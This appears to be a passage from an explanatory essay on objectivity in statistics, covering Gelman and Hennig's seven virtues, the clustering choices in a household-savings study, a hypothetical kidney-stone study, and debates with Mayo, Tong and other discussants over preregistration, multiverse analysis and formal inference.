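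An analyst can pursue all of these together, but they sometimes conflict. Pollsters, for example, broadly agree that random samples are best, and many distrust surveys that anyone can join. Gelman and his colleagues gave up some consensus to get closer to what voters thought. Before the 2012 American presidential election, they ran a survey that anyone could join on the Xbox games console and adjusted the answers to match the electorate. They argued that respondents to telephone polls were largely self-selected too, because about nine in ten people did not respond. By questioning many of the same people repeatedly, they found that some apparent swings in opinion arose because supporters of one candidate became less willing to answer after bad news.

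Transparency can be uncomfortable. When Gelman was modeling a drug for vision problems, the fitting program kept trying values that made no physical sense. His team tightened the priors and wrote a note to justify each one. For instance, they were fairly sure that patients' average score for visual acuity at the start lay between 40 and 60, and set the width of that prior to match. For another quantity, they wrote only that they used a certain width "because that's what we were given earlier". This is hardly a justification, but a critic can see from it which prior to question first.

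### Grouping households by their savings

Hennig and his co-author Liao faced a different kind of choice when they looked for social classes in a 2007 survey of American households' finances. They used a clustering program, which groups similar cases, but someone has to define "similar" for it.

For savings, they judged that $2 million differs from $1 million about as much as $2,000 differs from $1,000. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances, so they are a natural choice. But many people reported no savings, and zero has no logarithm. The usual repair is to add a constant c to every amount first, which makes the distance between savings of x and y

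|log(x + c) − log(y + c)|

The constant looks like a technicality, but it makes a big difference at the bottom of the scale:

| c | Distance from $0 to $100 | Distance from $100 to $200 | Distance from $1,000 to $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $200 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

When c is $1, the program never groups someone who has no savings with someone who has even a little. Many analysts would add 1 without thinking, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and so zero stays at zero. But an analyst who records savings in thousands of dollars and then adds 1 has in effect chosen a c of $1,000.

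The choice of c depends on whether a researcher wants to treat having no savings as a social condition of its own, and Hennig and Liao did not think c had a true value that the data could reveal. They argued for a value above $1, since otherwise the formula itself would create a separate group, and against using the raw amounts, since a few rich people would then dominate. They also tried other values and admitted that knowledge of the subject gave only weak guidance. Their choice was neither arbitrary nor forced, but Gelman and Hennig concede that they did not work out how to get other researchers to agree on it.

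Next, Hennig and Liao asked whether the groups were real or arbitrary lines drawn across a continuum. With more than 17,000 cases, almost any simple model fails a significance test, so rejecting a simple model without groups would have proved little. They instead built a model that had no groups but otherwise resembled the data as closely as they could manage, and simulated many data sets from it. The real data showed clearly stronger grouping than the simulated data. This test took far more judgement than testing a simple model, and it was much harder to pass, so in Mayo's terms it was more severe.

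### When everyone accepts a mistake

An analysis can seem to have all seven virtues and still be wrong. In a hypothetical study, ten hospitals compare the two kidney-stone operations, and each gets the same totals as before, with 78% success for open surgery and 83% for the less invasive operation. Nobody recorded stone size, and surgeons everywhere believe it did not influence the choice of operation. The investigators publish their plan beforehand, state that they assume the two groups of patients were similar, share their data, invite criticism, and try several models and priors. Every analysis favours the less invasive operation. With 7,000 patients the p-value is about 0.0000015, and the whole field accepts the result. But if surgeons did tend to choose open surgery for larger stones, the conclusion is wrong, because open surgery works better for both small and large stones.

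It is hard to say which virtue these investigators lack. They could test the stability of their result by repeating the study at an eleventh hospital, but if surgeons there choose patients in the same way, the mistake will only look more secure. To be impartial, they must consider rival explanations, but they can consider only those that somebody has thought of. Correspondence to reality helps most, because to meet it they must say what would prove them wrong. A trial that assigned the operations by coin toss would do so, but they would still have to run it. The list does make the mistake easier to find, because the false assumption is in print and a surgeon who knows better can challenge it.

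Discussants of Gelman and Hennig's paper described real cases that are not much better. Peter Thall, a statistician at a cancer centre in Houston, wrote that cancer researchers commonly compare treatments using trials in which every patient gets the same treatment, so a difference between two trials may come from the patients rather than the treatments. Thall thought that seeking consensus often reinforces such habits. Mervyn Stone had helped to show in print that a formula for distributing National Health Service funds relied on spurious tests. Its defenders stood by it anyway, and Stone asked what a checklist could have added.

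Gelman and Hennig agreed with Stone that honesty and transparency "are not enough", and said they had never meant that the list would solve most statistical problems. They still counted consensus as a virtue. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, had suggested treating agreement as a sign of objectivity that the other virtues help to produce. He and the philosopher L. A. Paul also objected to giving up truth as the aim of science. The kidney-stone case supports VanderWeele's view, because we can say that the surgeons all agree and are all mistaken only if we have a standard other than their agreement.

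### Objectivity as a property of a community

Stone's difficulty was that the people who used the formula did not have to answer him. Some philosophers would call this a failure of objectivity in the institution, whatever the merits of any one analysis. Helen Longino argued in her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge* that a scientific community is objective to the extent that it has public places for criticism, changes its views in response, shares some standards, and does not let status decide whose criticism counts. People who share an assumption rarely notice it, so a community needs members who don't share it. For example, a surgeon trained in a country with different customs might be the first to ask about the size of the stones.

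Sprenger (2017), in *Comment on "Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics"*, places Gelman and Hennig's proposal in this tradition, because openness about assumptions makes criticism easier. The philosopher Saana Jukola wanted the list to also cover social conditions, such as who pays for the research. Gelman and Hennig called this a valuable addition. It would require institutions to act as well as investigators, since an investigator can declare a conflict of interest alone, but it takes a journal or a funding body to make sure that a critic gets the data and a reply.

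Sprenger also asked whether impartiality means putting evidence before values or balancing values against one another. The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence is enough, for instance by demanding more when a mistake would hurt patients, but may not treat wanting a conclusion as evidence for it. Gelman and Hennig did not answer Sprenger directly, but they told another discussant that the threshold for a decision should depend on its context and aims, which fits Douglas's first point.

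### Would new words change anything?

Many of the 53 contributions to the published discussion support the list but doubt that changing the vocabulary will help. Christian Robert, who seconded the vote of thanks, agreed that every method involves choices. But in Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, he calls the proposal "far too idealistic". He thinks most users of statistics cannot or would not list their choices, because they are unaware of them or see nothing to apologize for. In the same collection, Julie Josse suggests that analysts leave choices unexplained because nobody cares enough to ask, and Gilles Celeux points out that finding out what effect the priors have in a complicated Bayesian model may take long and demanding checks.

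The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler expected the new terms to end up like the old ones, and thought "transparency" was already turning into a buzzword. He agreed with the diagnosis, though, and found it in the work of the economist Alfred Marshall, who said in 1885 that the "most reckless and treacherous of all theorists" is the one who claims "to let facts and figures speak for themselves". Harry Crane feared that researchers who now try to look objective would try to look virtuous instead. This danger is real, but greater for some of the new terms than for others. A reader can check a claim of transparency by asking for the protocol and the code, but a claim of impartiality is about as hard to check as one of objectivity.

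Committed Bayesians were happy to drop the words. Simon French, who described himself as a "card-carrying subjective Bayesian", said that subjectivism helped him understand his own analyses but that he needed something like the seven virtues to work with other people. Wagenmakers noted that as early as 1963 Jeffreys had wanted to discard "subjective" as hopelessly confusing. Although Wagenmakers agreed with Gelman and Hennig about the vocabulary, he criticized them for entertaining frequentism, which in his view does not measure evidence at all.

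On the frequentist side, Mayo (2018) argues in *The Myth of "The Myth of Objectivity"* for keeping the word "objective". Mayo thinks its several uses are a reason to work out which parts of the idea are worth defending. For Mayo, the most important part is "pushback", meaning that data regularly contradict what researchers expect and hope for, and that good methods make this happen sooner. Reducing objectivity to negotiation or consensus would lose this pushback. In the kidney-stone case, Mayo would give little weight to the surgeons' agreement and a great deal to a coin-toss trial that could contradict them.

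Hennig replied in a comment under Mayo's *Excerpt from Excursion 4 Tour I* (2018). He did not think objectivity was a myth, but he objected that people justify the word by one definition while their audience has another in mind. He found Mayo's account consistent with the seven virtues, though it did not cover all of them. The two seem to disagree more about whether a word that people misuse is worth keeping than about how to do statistics.

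In their rejoinder, Gelman and Hennig conceded to Stigler and another discussant that, from a purely intellectual point of view, "subjective" and "objective" might well describe two opposed approaches. They still wanted to avoid the words because arguments over them had "polluted the discourse in statistics". They told Crane that they did not intend the list as a requirement for publication.

It is unclear how much harm the words still do. Robert Winkler searched one issue of a leading statistics journal and found "subjective" or "objective" in only three of 31 articles, each time in passing, though he admitted that this was not a scientific survey. But Gelman keeps meeting the charge that Bayesian methods are subjective. *Bayesian inference with informative priors is not inherently "subjective"* answers that using background information to set a prior is no more subjective than deciding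 which kind of regression to run. Nicholas Cox suggested keeping the words but always qualifying them. A phrase like "objective, in that a fixed rule chose the prior" is clumsy but doesn't mislead anyone, and this compromise would satisfy most of these people.

### Three changes in practice

Analysts can also change what they do. Suppose the vitamin C investigator records ten symptoms, from coughs to headaches, in all 17 pairs. If vitamin C does nothing and the symptoms vary independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them gives a p-value below 0.05. An investigator who reports only that symptom will seem to have made a discovery. Statisticians have proposed three policies that would help:

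| Policy | What the investigator does | What it guards against | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the analysis in advance | Names one symptom and one test before the trial | Choosing an analysis because of its result | A plan that was bad to begin with |
| Report alternatives | Publishes all ten results, with different tests and exclusions | A conclusion that rests on one doubtful choice | Errors that all the alternatives share |
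| Keep formal inference out of exploration | Publishes counts and graphs without p-values, then tests the best candidate on new pairs | Mistaking a lucky find for a successful test | Readers' own guesses about how surprising the find is |

None of these would have corrected the kidney-stone study, which needed a different way of assigning patients.

The first policy, *preregistration*, means filing a dated public plan before seeing the data. It would probably have restrained Miao and colleagues' AI agents, whose beliefs affected their results mainly after they began reacting to what they had found. But preregistration does not make analysts agree. The 29 red-card teams could all have preregistered and still disagreed just as widely.

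A plan can also stop analysts from correcting a mistake. Gelman's team changed its priors for the vision drug after the first model produced absurd values, which a strict plan would not have allowed. Marc Vandemeulebroecke, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, pointed out in the discussion that this freedom suits researchers who are still learning about a drug. When they later have to confirm what they have learned, they need to fix the analysis and limit false positives. Gelman and Hennig accepted the aim but would rather set the threshold according to the costs and benefits of the decision than use the conventional 0.05. Their approach makes sense for an agency evaluating a drug, but letting the company that sells the drug choose the threshold after seeing the results would be risky.

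Reporting alternatives is the policy closest to Gelman and Hennig's idea of stability. VanderWeele thought that being aware of other perspectives was too weak, and that analysts should test whether their conclusion holds under them. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer proposed an "uncertainty pyramid", which shows how the range of answers narrows as the assumptions become stricter. For the original 13 wins in 17, suppose readers may start with any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 that vitamin C does nothing, and may choose any value from 0.6 to 1 as the largest success rate they expect. Their final probabilities that it does nothing then run from 0.03 to 0.86. If they all start at even odds, the range shrinks to between 0.21 and 0.41. If they also agree on a largest rate of 0.9, the probability is 0.21. Readers can see from these ranges how much of the precision came from the assumptions and how much from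 the 17 pairs.

The difficulty is deciding which alternatives to include. Josse cites a team that counted more than 200 million possible ways to analyse one data set. AI agents can now run many of these easily, but that does not address the complaint that multiverse analyses often include options nobody has justified. Including many bad analyses can make a sound conclusion look fragile or a poor one look robust.

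Christopher Tong made the most radical of the three proposals in his 2019 article "Statistical Inference Enables Bad Science; Statistical Thinking Enables Good Science". He argued that formal inference "should play no role in most scientific research", because most research is exploratory. Exploratory researchers need to try many models, and the error rates calculated for the final model don't account for that search. Tong would let them build, criticize and compare models freely, but not attach p-values or confidence intervals to the one they choose until they have new data. He accepts formal inference in studies such as the large final trials of a new drug.

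In *Don't divorce statistical inference from "statistical thinking"*, Mayo (2024) prints an exchange with Tong about this. They disagree partly about the word "inference". Mayo applies it to any use of data to solve a statistical problem, while Tong means only estimating or testing the parameters of a statistical model, so Tong can say that astronomers from Copernicus to Newton learned from data without statistical inference. Mayo also has objections that don't depend on the definition. Box, whom Tong cites, thought researchers exploring data needed significance tests because people see patterns in almost anything. Tong also distrusts cross-validation and the bootstrap because they cannot remove every source of error, and Mayo replies that this would matter only if researchers had to use them without thinking. Mayo also fears that students will take Tong's article as permission to skip their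 hardest course.

A reviewer of Tong's article asked whether giving no measure of uncertainty is better than giving an imperfect one, and Mayo doubts that Tong has an adequate answer. The example of the ten symptoms suggests that the answer depends on what the investigator recorded. An investigator who kept track of all ten can tell readers that chance alone would produce a result this striking about 40% of the time. That figure is imperfect, because coughs and sore throats are not independent, but it is much more useful than a bare count of 13 wins in 17. If nobody knows how many symptoms or subgroups the investigator looked at, nobody can calculate such a figure, and Tong is right that the investigator should wait for new data.
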